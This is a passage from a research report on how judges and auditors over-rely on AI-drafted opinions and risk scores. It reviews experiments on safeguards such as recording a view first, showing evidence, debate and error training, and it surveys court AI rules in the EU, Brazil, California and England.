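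In Los Angeles, by contrast, the researchers established the correct answer for each requirement before anyone used the tool. Their experiment with students is therefore better evidence about accuracy than the much larger Pakistani experiment with judges. The Pakistani experiment is more useful for judging whether judges will use such a tool in their daily work, and what they will use it for.

### Highlighting helped, summaries didn't

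*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 206 students from nine US law schools read three legal complaints, answered factual questions about each, and then rated whether the plaintiff should win. The experiment took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

The researchers randomly gave students a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither. The more a word had influenced the summary, the darker its highlighting was.

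Students with only highlighting finished in under 16 minutes on average, compared with over 22 minutes for those without help, or about 30% faster. They answered the factual questions just as accurately. The summary alone saved no time, perhaps because one sentence couldn't answer detailed questions about a complaint. Students with both kinds of help were slower than those with highlighting alone.

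Neither kind of help changed students' views on whether the plaintiff should win, even though the summaries stated the plaintiff's allegations as facts. One read, in part, "Defendant wrongfully attempted to collect a debt allegedly owed by plaintiff". The students also had the full complaint, which was just as one-sided, so the summary added little that could have changed their minds. Unlike INACIA's paragraph on the merits, the summaries didn't assess the claim. With about 50 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small shift.

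Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints for which two attorneys had both rated the AI summary good enough to publish, which was 58 of the 100 they considered. The results therefore show how a working tool affects speed, but not whether students would have noticed a bad summary.

Later experiments with language models suggest something similar. Nielsen and colleagues describe one in which law students completed four realistic drafting tasks with a model's help. The students worked faster, sometimes much faster, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

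### Do judges simply defer?

American criminal courts have used risk scores for years. The scores use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and the judge sees them before deciding on bail or a sentence. If judges routinely deferred to machines, the effect should be easy to see in these courts.

In a March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on these decisions. The best evidence is a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their decisions matched defendants' later behaviour no better or worse than those of judges who received no score.

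Judges might have made most of the same decisions without the score, so the 70% doesn't measure how often it changed a decision. They departed from the recommendation in nearly a third of cases, so they probably weren't deferring to it blindly. Prison officials in Catalonia, who need a colleague's approval to change a rating, rarely disagree with their tool's ratings. The contrast suggests that the rules around a tool may matter as much as people's attitude to machines, though a comparison of two different systems in two countries is weak evidence.

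Other studies also found that judges often departed from a tool's recommendations. In Virginia, judges were more lenient than the tool recommended with young defendants and harsher with Black defendants. The tool's influence there shrank over time, which suggests that judges were not developing a habit of deferring to it.

Overriding an algorithm can make a judge's decision better or worse. One analysis of bail decisions found that an algorithm's recommendations were needlessly harsh more often than the judges' own decisions, so following them more closely would have led to worse decisions. In another study, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

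Some scores seem to change decisions. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of Travis County, Texas, where fewer defendants stayed in jail before trial after the county began giving judges scores in most cases. A combined analysis of 22 studies also found a small drop in detention, but the drop disappeared when the analysts removed studies with serious weaknesses.

Judges don't seem to simply defer to machines, at least when given risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found no over-reliance, which fairly describes the research, but the studies mostly measured overall agreement and outcomes, not what judges did when a particular score was wrong. The review also draws mainly on American research and leaves out tools that write documents.

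Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail hearings in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges' resistance to scores may therefore have more to do with the scores themselves than with a general reluctance to follow advice.

### Why a written opinion may work differently

A judge often has a good reason to override a risk score, because the judge has information that the score leaves out. For example, a defendant may show remorse in court, which no database records. An auditor who reads a model's opinion on Aurora's complaint usually has the same file that the model was given. She may know more about how the TCU treats low bids, but she has less private information than the judge that would give her a reason to override the model's opinion.

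Judges also have aims that a risk score doesn't reflect, so they may jail a low-risk defendant because the crime was serious. But a preliminary merit assessment addresses the same question the auditor has to answer, so she can't dismiss it as irrelevant.

An auditor who rejects a finished draft also has more work to do than a judge who ignores a score, because she has to write another draft with her own reasons and citations. When she is behind on her cases, that extra work may lead her to accept an opinion she would have doubted had it come as a percentage.

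Mistakes are also easier to discover with risk scores than with opinions on the merits. A judge who releases someone because of a low score may well hear about it if the person misses the court date. But if an auditor closes a sound complaint because a model rated it unfounded, later events are unlikely to reveal the mistake, so the auditor gets little chance to learn when to distrust the tool.

All this suggests that a written opinion could have more influence than a score. It could also be more useful. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that risk scores may have achieved little partly because a single number gives a judge little information. A written opinion can point to a document the auditor has overlooked, which a number can't do.

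Whether the reasons help or mislead probably depends on whether the reader can check them. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's wrong recommendations, and later work suggesting that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. Their tool therefore shows passages from the file instead of describing how the model reached its conclusion.

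If the tool gave Aurora's false-certificate allegation a 70% chance of success without explanation, the auditor would still have to look for reasons herself, and she would find none in the file. A fluent explanation could lead her to skip that search, unless the tool had to quote its evidence.

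## Which safeguards reduce undue reliance?

Requiring a tool to quote its evidence is one of several ways to keep an auditor checking its opinions. Most experiments on these safeguards involve people judging meals, medical images or trivia, so they give a rough idea of which safeguards work but not of how much they would help a court.

### Recording a view first

The auditor reads Aurora's complaint and writes a provisional view on each allegation before opening the language model's assessment. This gives her a starting point of her own and a chance to notice that the file contains nothing about Boreal's certificate.

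*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three safeguards with 199 people online, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI gave wrong suggestions for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to choose for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button, obstacles that psychologists call cognitive forcing. When the AI was wrong, 64% of those who saw the suggestion immediately followed it, compared with 48% of those who faced an obstacle. The obstacles raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, slightly less than half of the way to the 49% achieved by people with no AI.

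Across all meals, the obstacles made no real difference to accuracy (57% right with them, 56% without). These figures imply that people who faced an obstacle did about 19 points better when the AI was wrong and about 5 points worse when it was right. At those rates, obstacles would reduce overall accuracy by nearly 4 points if the tool were wrong only once in 20 opinions. A court might still want them if the mistakes they prevent are more serious than the ones they cause.

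*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect among professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays, and those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds afterwards, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI outperformed the radiologists, so the group that saw its findings at the start was slightly more accurate. Recording a diagnosis first took no extra time. In the Spanish experiments on guilt, much of the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong rating.

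Summaries raise the same problem. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to rate products from customer reviews and AI summaries of those reviews. The summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had similar influence in either order. People rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more. AssertIA's written-conclusion step may therefore protect an auditor less if she has already read an AI-generated briefing. Asking her whether the briefing influenced her won't establish whether it did.

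A recorded view also does little to reduce undue reliance when the model agrees with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they share its conclusion. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, mention a study of a Chinese court where judges decided the outcome and then had a model justify it. An auditor who rightly believes that the hospital ignored Aurora's reply may fail to catch an invented ruling because it supports her view.

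Requiring auditors to assess each allegation before they see the draft becomes a formality if they type "inconclusive" every time to unlock it. That would be harder to do if each entry needed a sentence and a page reference. A court could also save effort by using the step selectively, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that forced pauses reduced inappropriate reliance when users' trust in the AI was high.

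### Showing evidence without a verdict

A tool could show the auditor Aurora's upload receipt next to the hospital's decision and leave the conclusion to her. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with several others. They asked 80 people to check difficult factual claims, such as that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often people were right, depending on what they saw and whether ChatGPT was right.

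| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Verdict and explanation, plus passages | 87% | 43% |

People who saw only the passages were 8 points less accurate when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points more accurate when it was wrong, than people who saw its verdict and explanation. The two groups would be equally accurate overall if ChatGPT were wrong about 30% of the time. If a tool were wrong 5% of the time, the same rates would give 78% accuracy with passages alone and 84% with the verdict and explanation. Hiding the verdict therefore reduces accuracy more as tools improve, though people might also check a better tool less. Each group had only 16 people, so the 30% figure is approximate.

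People also took longer with the passages: 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation. A court attorney with four minutes per file would probably skim the passages.

Leaving out the verdict also achieves little if the selected evidence implies one. A panel that shows only documents favourable to Aurora amounts to an opinion in her favour. And a hurried auditor can still paste the passages into a chatbot and ask who should win. For the false-certificate allegation, the tool has only Aurora's accusation to show, so it should list what it searched. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the file lacks evidence or the search missed it.

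### Arguing both sides

Showing users arguments for both sides keeps them from relying on a single confident explanation. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised users' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. On those figures, the method raises overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong more than 40% of the time. Presenting both sides can also make a clear case look open. The upload receipt shows that Aurora replied on time, so an equally long argument that it didn't would only confuse the auditor.

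Results with newer models are more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), lay people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, before and after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated it. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the 9-point difference in final accuracy.

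The 2023 study *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between humans and 74% after hearing a single human advocate. With AI advocates, accuracy was about the same after a debate (78%) as after hearing one advocate (80%). The AI debaters quoted less useful evidence and argued poorly for wrong answers. Current models argue much better, which makes hearing only one of them more dangerous and may make debate more valuable.

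Panels can also get independent opinions from their members. Carro and colleagues found that combining people's separate answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their individual accuracy. A court could have ministers record their votes before they discuss the case.

Some legal scholars have suggested that judges ask a chatbot for the best arguments on each side. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman object that judges would still be exposed to anchoring and to answers that change between runs. They suspect that judges will turn to chatbots mostly in hard cases, where judges are least able to notice a mistake. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on judges.

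Presenting arguments for both sides doubles the amount of reading, and it is only a formality if the second side gets a token paragraph. Requiring an equally long objection isn't ideal either. ChatGPT sometimes agreed with a claim it was supposed to refute, and readers took this to mean that the other side had no good argument.

### Displaying doubt or declining to answer

A tool can express confidence in its opinion as a percentage, through cautious wording, or not at all. The evidence on percentages is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. In the meal experiment, one group saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, and did no better than the group that saw only the explanation.

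Confidence scores like Meta AI's in the Indian contract cases would only mislead an auditor, because they were high on every wrong verdict. Cautious wording can mislead in the same way, though *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that people rely less on wrong answers containing phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", depending on the phrase. Readers will learn to ignore a warning that appears on every draft.

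Declining to answer is safer for the false-certificate allegation, because the auditor then has no wrong opinion to anchor on. But it gives auditors more work. If a tool declined one case in ten at the TCU, auditors would have to assess about 200 cases a year without its opinion. They might also assume that the tool is reliable whenever it does answer.

### Links that make checking cheap

In the experiments with meals and trivia, people who saw a wrong suggestion with an explanation did worse than people with no AI. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone. The paper treats checking as a choice about effort, in which people will often skip verifying an explanation if it takes as long as doing the work.

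This accounts for many of the disappointing results. The AI in the meal experiment made mistakes by overlooking the main source of carbohydrate. Its explanation compared replacements for a different ingredient, so checking those comparisons wouldn't reveal the error. In the trivia experiment, the explanation with citations came with about 1,900 words of passages. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone, so adding the explanation didn't make checking faster. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people were accurate 43% of the time, not significantly better than the 35% with the explanation alone.

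A link that opens Aurora's upload receipt at the right line takes seconds to check, but a link to the first page of a long ruling saves little work. Even with good links, an attorney in Los Angeles who spent 30 seconds on each of 12 requirements would need six minutes per request, and the court allows about four. The court would have to allow more time or focus the checking on the requirements that the tool most often gets wrong.

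Links to sources offer little protection when readers take their presence as proof. A court can log how often auditors open them, but an auditor may open a page without reading it. The links also don't lead to contrary rulings that the tool left out.

### Training on the tool's known errors

Warnings are more useful to auditors when they say where to look for mistakes. Based on the Default Assistant's results, a warning could say "Check the date of the last payment yourself, because the tool gets this requirement wrong in about one case in seven," rather than just "AI can make mistakes." *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gave workers this kind of information, telling them that the AI was right 85% of the time and sometimes missed images that look easy to people. This was partly to stop them from abandoning the tool after a single mistake, so training can also help prevent under-reliance.

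General professional experience only partly protects against undue reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built up trust, as months of using a good tool might. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

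Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision worked better than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. The lectures in Pakistan changed what judges used JudgeGPT for, but the trial didn't measure whether judges caught more of its errors. Training can also go out of date when the vendor changes the model, since the new model may make different mistakes. Ho and Martin propose a secure test environment, run by the judiciary, where judges could try models. Staff could learn a new model's faults there before using it on live cases.

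### Redesigning the screen

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that the ordinary chat window encourages over-reliance because it shows one answer and hides how much answers vary. They propose showing many answers side by side, saving them with the prompts and dates, and highlighting important passages without hiding the rest. For drafting, they suggest retrieving examples from earlier documents instead of generating text.

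They illustrate the first two ideas with a US insurance case in which Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. ChatGPT leaned towards yes and Google's Bard was noncommittal. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the opinion appeared. In March 2025, the researchers used ChainForge, a free tool for repeatedly querying several models, to put the question to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 ten times each. All ten GPT-4 answers were yes or close to it, and all ten Gemini answers leaned towards no. The answer depended heavily on the model, but these results can't establish whether Newsom's single Bard answer was typical.

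In a later case, Newsom collected 30 answers on what "physically restrained" means. The researchers repeated that exercise using software that gives similar sentences the same colour, so a reader can quickly see what the answers share. They warn against relying on agreement among answers, and cite research in which consistent wrong answers led people to doubt their own correct beliefs. Ten matching opinions that Boreal's certificate is false could be harder to resist than one.

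Only some of these proposals have evidence from users. Highlighting saved law students time without changing their views of the claim, and a related display helped general readers understand texts faster and more accurately. Researchers have tested the example-retrieval tool with writers, but not on legal work. The side-by-side display of court questions is only a demonstration, so it is unknown whether it would help judges reject wrong opinions. Saving every answer is still useful, because a court can't measure reliance later if it doesn't know what its auditors saw.

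### Measuring reliance in live use

The override rate, the share of machine opinions that auditors reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether the rejected opinions were wrong. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 opinions and auditors reject 50. The override rate is 5% whether they caught every error or rejected 50 correct opinions and accepted every wrong one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) therefore counts overrides of wrong advice separately from overrides of correct advice.

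A low rate of disagreement with a tool is hard to interpret. Officials in Catalonia rarely disagree with the ratings of their prison risk tool, although Agudo and colleagues report that only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend. The low disagreement could be a sign of over-reliance, or the officials may mostly be agreeing with correct low-risk ratings, which the 18% doesn't cover.

To find out which overrides were justified, a court needs an independent answer. Blind double review can provide one:

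1. The court draws a random sample of machine opinions, including those that auditors accepted.
2. A second auditor assesses each file without seeing the machine's opinion or the first auditor's decision.
3. If any of the three answers differ, a senior reviewer decides without knowing where each came from.
4. The court counts how many wrong machine opinions the first auditor accepted.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree for good reasons. In the X-ray study, 10 to 13 specialists had labelled each image, and they agreed only weakly on the images chosen to be difficult. Two auditors could also reasonably differ on whether "may" in article 59 implies a duty, so the court should count disagreements about law separately from mistakes about what the file contains.

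Double review measures how many errors get through, but not how many the AI caused. Recording the auditor's first view helps identify those. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first view already matches the AI's advice. The informative cases are those where the two differ and the auditor either adopts the AI's view or keeps their own.

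A court can also withhold the machine's opinion in a random share of cases and compare those decisions with the rest. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) recommends rerunning some cases with a human alone and others with the AI alone. In its medical data, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it, but not better than the AI alone. Comparing them only with unaided clinicians would have missed the second result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how such an experiment can itself change behaviour. For instance, an auditor who sees the tool's opinion in nearly every case may respond differently from one who sees it occasionally.

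### How many cases to review

A good tool makes few errors, so measuring how people respond to them takes many cases. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a court has to review about 600 opinions to observe 30 errors:

30 / 0.05 = 600

The 30 errors expected in 600 cases are an average, and the actual number could easily be anywhere from 20 to 40. If the auditors accepted 12 of 30 errors, the over-reliance rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 58%. Narrowing that interval to roughly 10 points either side would take about 92 errors, or 1,840 cases, which is nearly a year's worth at the TCU. Repeating the full human work on 600 cases would cost about $1 million at the estimated $1,750 each, though reviewing only the merits would be much cheaper.

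A perfect record also proves less than it seems to. Suppose auditors let none of 60 known errors through. If they really missed 5% of errors, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or nearly one in 20. The true rate could therefore still be about 5%. Finding 60 natural errors would take around 1,200 cases.

Planting errors in test drafts is quicker, but someone has to remove them before the drafts reach the panel. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and auditors who find several may become unusually careful.

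Comparing decisions made with and without the tool takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 7%, a court would need about 1,350 cases in each group. That is more than a year of TCU complaints, so smaller courts would have to pool their results with others that use the same tool in the same way.

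## What do the rules require, and are the parties told?

Few rules require courts to use the safeguards best supported by evidence. Existing rules mostly cover broader questions: whether a model may assess the merits of a complaint like Aurora's at all, what a person must do with the result, whether anyone must tell the parties, and whether the parties can contest what the model wrote.

Rules and guidance from five bodies cover at least some of these questions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the judiciary, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. California's Judicial Council adopted a binding rule on generative AI, rule 10.430, and an advisory standard for judges, standard 10.80. The judiciary of England and Wales updated its guidance for judges in October 2025, and UNESCO published non-binding guidelines for courts that December.

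| | May a model assess the merits? | Human review | Telling the parties | Contesting the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as a high-risk system | Trained overseers who can override it | Required for natural persons | Right to an explanation of the AI's role |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Yes, often as a high-risk use | Judge must check and revise | Judge may choose; court keeps a log | Ordinary appeal |
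| California | Yes | Reasonable steps to verify accuracy | Required only for work written entirely by AI | Hearing or appeal |
| England and Wales | Not recommended for legal analysis | Judge is personally responsible | No general duty | Ordinary appeal |
| UNESCO | Yes, as assistance | A human decides | Recommended | Recommended |

### May a model assess the merits?

Annex III of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. A model that rates Aurora's low-bid allegation as well founded fits this description. Courts may still use high-risk systems, but their providers must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary work that doesn't affect individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.

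A provider can also claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment, and doesn't profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deny this exemption to functions whose output materially influences the examination of an individual case, so a vendor would have difficulty arguing that a *preliminary* merit assessment is preparatory by definition. Requiring a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

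The guidelines would also treat linked components as one system. A vendor couldn't avoid the rules by having one software agent list Aurora's allegations, another find the law and a third write the conclusion. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that tools for lawyers fall outside the category because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The European Commission published the guidelines for consultation in May 2026, so the final wording may differ.

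None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. For stand-alone systems, including those for courts, they will begin on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A European court that starts using such a tool today will have almost a year before the duties apply.

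Brazil's Resolution 615 also sorts uses by risk. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom served on the CNJ's working group on generative AI, compare it to the AI Act. The resolution bans some uses, including predicting reoffending from personality traits. Forming conclusive judgments about how a legal rule or precedent applies to specific facts is high-risk. Producing supporting text is low-risk if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits.

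If the resolution applied to the TCU's two systems, that distinction would put them in different risk categories. INACIA generated its own conclusion on each allegation, so it would probably be high-risk, although a lawyer could argue that a first opinion isn't "conclusive". AssertIA's drafting agent writes arguments for a conclusion the auditor has already stated, so it looks low-risk. But an auditor can ask a drafting tool what to conclude and then enter the answer as an instruction, in which case the low-risk category would no longer fit.

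The guidance for England and Wales is more cautious. It does not recommend AI for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots don't produce convincing reasoning. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but it is a weaker reason now. Suttle (2026) reports in *Judge Dread?* that Ireland's guidelines also caution judges against relying on AI for legal analysis. Private dispute resolution has gone much further in using AI. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI-led service in which a person's role is to "review and validate" the output. The AI Act's high-risk category covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution.

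### What does the human have to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires a court that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

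A requirement of awareness is easy to meet, though. A provider might argue that a standing notice about automation bias on every draft is enough. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no maximum rate of over-reliance, and it doesn't require reviewers to form their own view before seeing the model's output. Regulators could demand more through technical standards, but a court that does only what the article requires may not learn whether its staff catch errors.

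Under Resolution 615, a Brazilian judge may not use generative AI as an autonomous decision-maker. The judge has to guide, check and revise its work, and remains fully responsible for the decision. Judges in England and Wales are also personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. This responsibility gives judges a reason to check the AI's work, but it has no effect on a mistake unless the judge or someone else discovers it.

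California's rule 10.430 requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy telling users to take reasonable steps to verify its output. The policy must cover court staff in all their work, but judges only in tasks outside their adjudicative role. When judges decide cases, they fall under standard 10.80, which gives similar advice but says "should". So a research attorney who uses a model to write a memo has a binding duty to verify it, while a judge who uses one to write the ruling has only advice, apart from the general rules of judicial ethics.

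Some judges have preferred a ban. The federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew his flawed opinion in 2025 banned his staff from using AI in research and drafting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). He said the student who had used AI came from a law school that already prohibited it in internships. A supervisor who sees only the finished draft can't easily enforce a ban.

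### Do the parties find out, and can they object?

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a court that uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about natural persons will have to inform them. This would cover someone whose debt case a model had assessed, but probably not Aurora, which is a company. The high-risk category for courts isn't limited to cases about natural persons, so in an EU court the tool that assessed Aurora's complaint could be high-risk even though Aurora had no right to be told about it.

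Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to people who consider that a decision with legal effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies have some fundamental rights, including the right to a fair hearing, so Aurora might be able to use Article 86. But an explanation of the model's role might not include what the model wrote. If the court explained only that an AI system had "assisted with legal analysis", Aurora wouldn't know that the model had overlooked its upload receipt.

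In Brazil, a judge who uses generative AI to help draft a decision may mention it in the text but doesn't have to. The court's internal system must record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. These records could help auditors compare logged cases with the rest, but they do little for a litigant who doesn't know there is a record to ask about.

Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. A decent argument for this is that judges already don't disclose when a clerk wrote the first draft. A losing party can also attack the reasons in the judgment, including any reliance on an invented ruling, whether they came from a clerk or a language model.

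Knowing that a model was involved still helps a lawyer decide which mistakes to look for. If a model wrote the first draft, for example, the lawyer might check whether the quoted rulings are still in force and whether the model saw the reply brief. UNESCO's guidelines include both transparent use and contestability among their principles, and a party can't make much use of contestability without knowing that a model was used.

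A judge may sign an order before hearing the agency, so the agency may also be unable to contest a preliminary merit assessment until after the order is signed. None of the five texts gives the parties a general right to see the model's opinion before the judge does, or to have someone decide the question again without it.

### What binds a court of accounts?

Very little of this binds the TCU. EU law doesn't apply to it. The CNJ's authority covers the judiciary, whereas Brazil's Constitution places the TCU alongside Congress as its external auditor. Resolution 615 could serve as a model, but the TCU would have to adopt it or write its own rules.

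Whether the EU's AI Act treats an audit body's model as high-risk depends on what the body is doing. The Act refers to a "judicial authority" without defining the term. Italy's Court of Auditors tries officials for losses of public money, and a model that assessed such a claim would probably be high-risk. It is less clear whether a tool for the same court's ordinary audits would be. California's rule applies to the state's courts, and the guidance for England and Wales applies to judges and their support staff, so neither covers government auditors.

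Older Brazilian law protects some parties. Súmula Vinculante 3, a binding Supreme Court precedent, generally requires the TCU to hear anyone who benefits from an administrative act before annulling it. Boreal could therefore contest the reasons for annulling the tender that was decided in its favour. Aurora is in a weaker position, because the TCU doesn't automatically treat a complainant as a party. If a model wrongly rates Aurora's complaint as unfounded and the auditor agrees, Aurora may have no right to appeal.

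Brazil's data protection law binds the TCU and gives people the right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. Aurora cannot use this right because it is a company, and because an auditor and a minister sign off on its case, so the decision is not solely automated.

Public audit standards set expectations that the court rules mostly lack. The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) expects auditors to exercise professional scepticism and to document their work in enough detail that an experienced auditor with no previous knowledge of the case can follow how they reached their conclusions. In Aurora's complaint, this is a good reason to keep the model's first opinion in the file, along with the auditor's changes. Without these records, a second auditor would see only a finished paragraph about the certificate and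 could not tell where it came from.

INTOSAI also has principles for audit bodies that act as courts, which call for a fair trial and a way to challenge judgments. It adopted them in 2019, before anyone was using language models for this work, so they don't settle whether a fair trial requires telling the parties that a model was used.

### An AI clerk in Los Angeles and Riverside

Two California courts show how the rules on review and disclosure work in practice. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting Learned Hand, a tool for judges that uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, founded the startup that built it, which is also called Learned Hand.

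According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, the AI tool Learned Hand can condense hundreds of pages of filings and can draft rulings using samples of a judge's writing. The court intends to use it mainly on civil motions, such as requests for summary judgment, where a judge decides a case without a trial. Judges may find it harder to read a draft sceptically when it is in their own style, though there doesn't seem to be any research on this.

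Mihalovich and Johnson report in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that Los Angeles is paying roughly $314,000 for its contract and Riverside is paying $10,000. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys use the tool for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. In Riverside, seven civil and probate attorneys have access and mostly use it to draft research memos. Riverside's chief executive, Jason Galkin, said the court doesn't use it for tentative rulings.

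The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases, including on motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. In Riverside, Klapper proposed starting with a common civil motion and expanding quickly. For criminal cases, the court suggested he focus on those with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions. Galkin said there were no set criteria for expansion because the court was still finding out whether the tool helped staff at all.

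The most troubling possible use is on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was tainted by racial bias. A judge who attended a court luncheon in March told Mihalovich and Johnson that two leading judges had described how the tool could write tentative decisions on whether to deny these petitions or let them proceed. Prisoners file the petitions themselves, and the court appoints a lawyer only if it finds that a petition has merit. A wrong preliminary assessment could therefore deprive a prisoner of the lawyer who might have exposed the mistake. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, and Klapper both denied planning this use. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it but said that nothing had begun.

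### Why the parties may not know

Los Angeles requires judges in the pilot to review and edit every AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written a document *entirely*. If the judges follow the rules, every tentative ruling from the pilot will contain at least one human edit, so the court will never have to disclose these rulings as AI-written. On a literal reading, this is true even if the judge only corrects a comma.

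It is unclear from the court's statements whether the tool has been used on live cases. A spokesperson said in May that the court was testing it on motions judges had already decided and was months or even years from implementing such a tool. But Slayton said judges and attorneys were using it to help draft tentative rulings. Both could be true if the drafts are exercises on decided motions, but then it would be odd to require judges to edit them before they become tentative rulings. The contract allows testing on live cases, and both courts declined to say whether litigants know the tool is being tested on their cases.

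The courts' best defence is that judges have always had help from research attorneys and law clerks. The court says it holds the tool to the same standards as those employees, and Slayton promised quarterly evaluations. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, sees a duty to explore whether AI has a place in the courts, and a pilot is a way to do that. Klapper adds that a machine is easier to test for bias than a human.

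The last argument would be more convincing if Learned Hand, which says it tests for bias and accuracy, had released any figures as of May. Court officials also wouldn't describe in detail how they would decide whether to expand. The company also checks every sentence of a draft against its cited sources, which should catch many invented quotations but can't reveal a contrary ruling that the draft leaves out.

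Critics worry most about anchoring. One Los Angeles judge outside the pilot told the Times that an AI's tentative decision becomes a reference point even for a judge who doesn't adopt it. District Attorney Nathan Hochman made the same point about law clerks, whose drafts he thinks greatly influence judges who haven't yet taken a position. His comparison partly helps the court, because it means the problem existed before the tool. But a clerk usually works for one judge, and a faulty model could make the same mistake for all six judges in the pilot.

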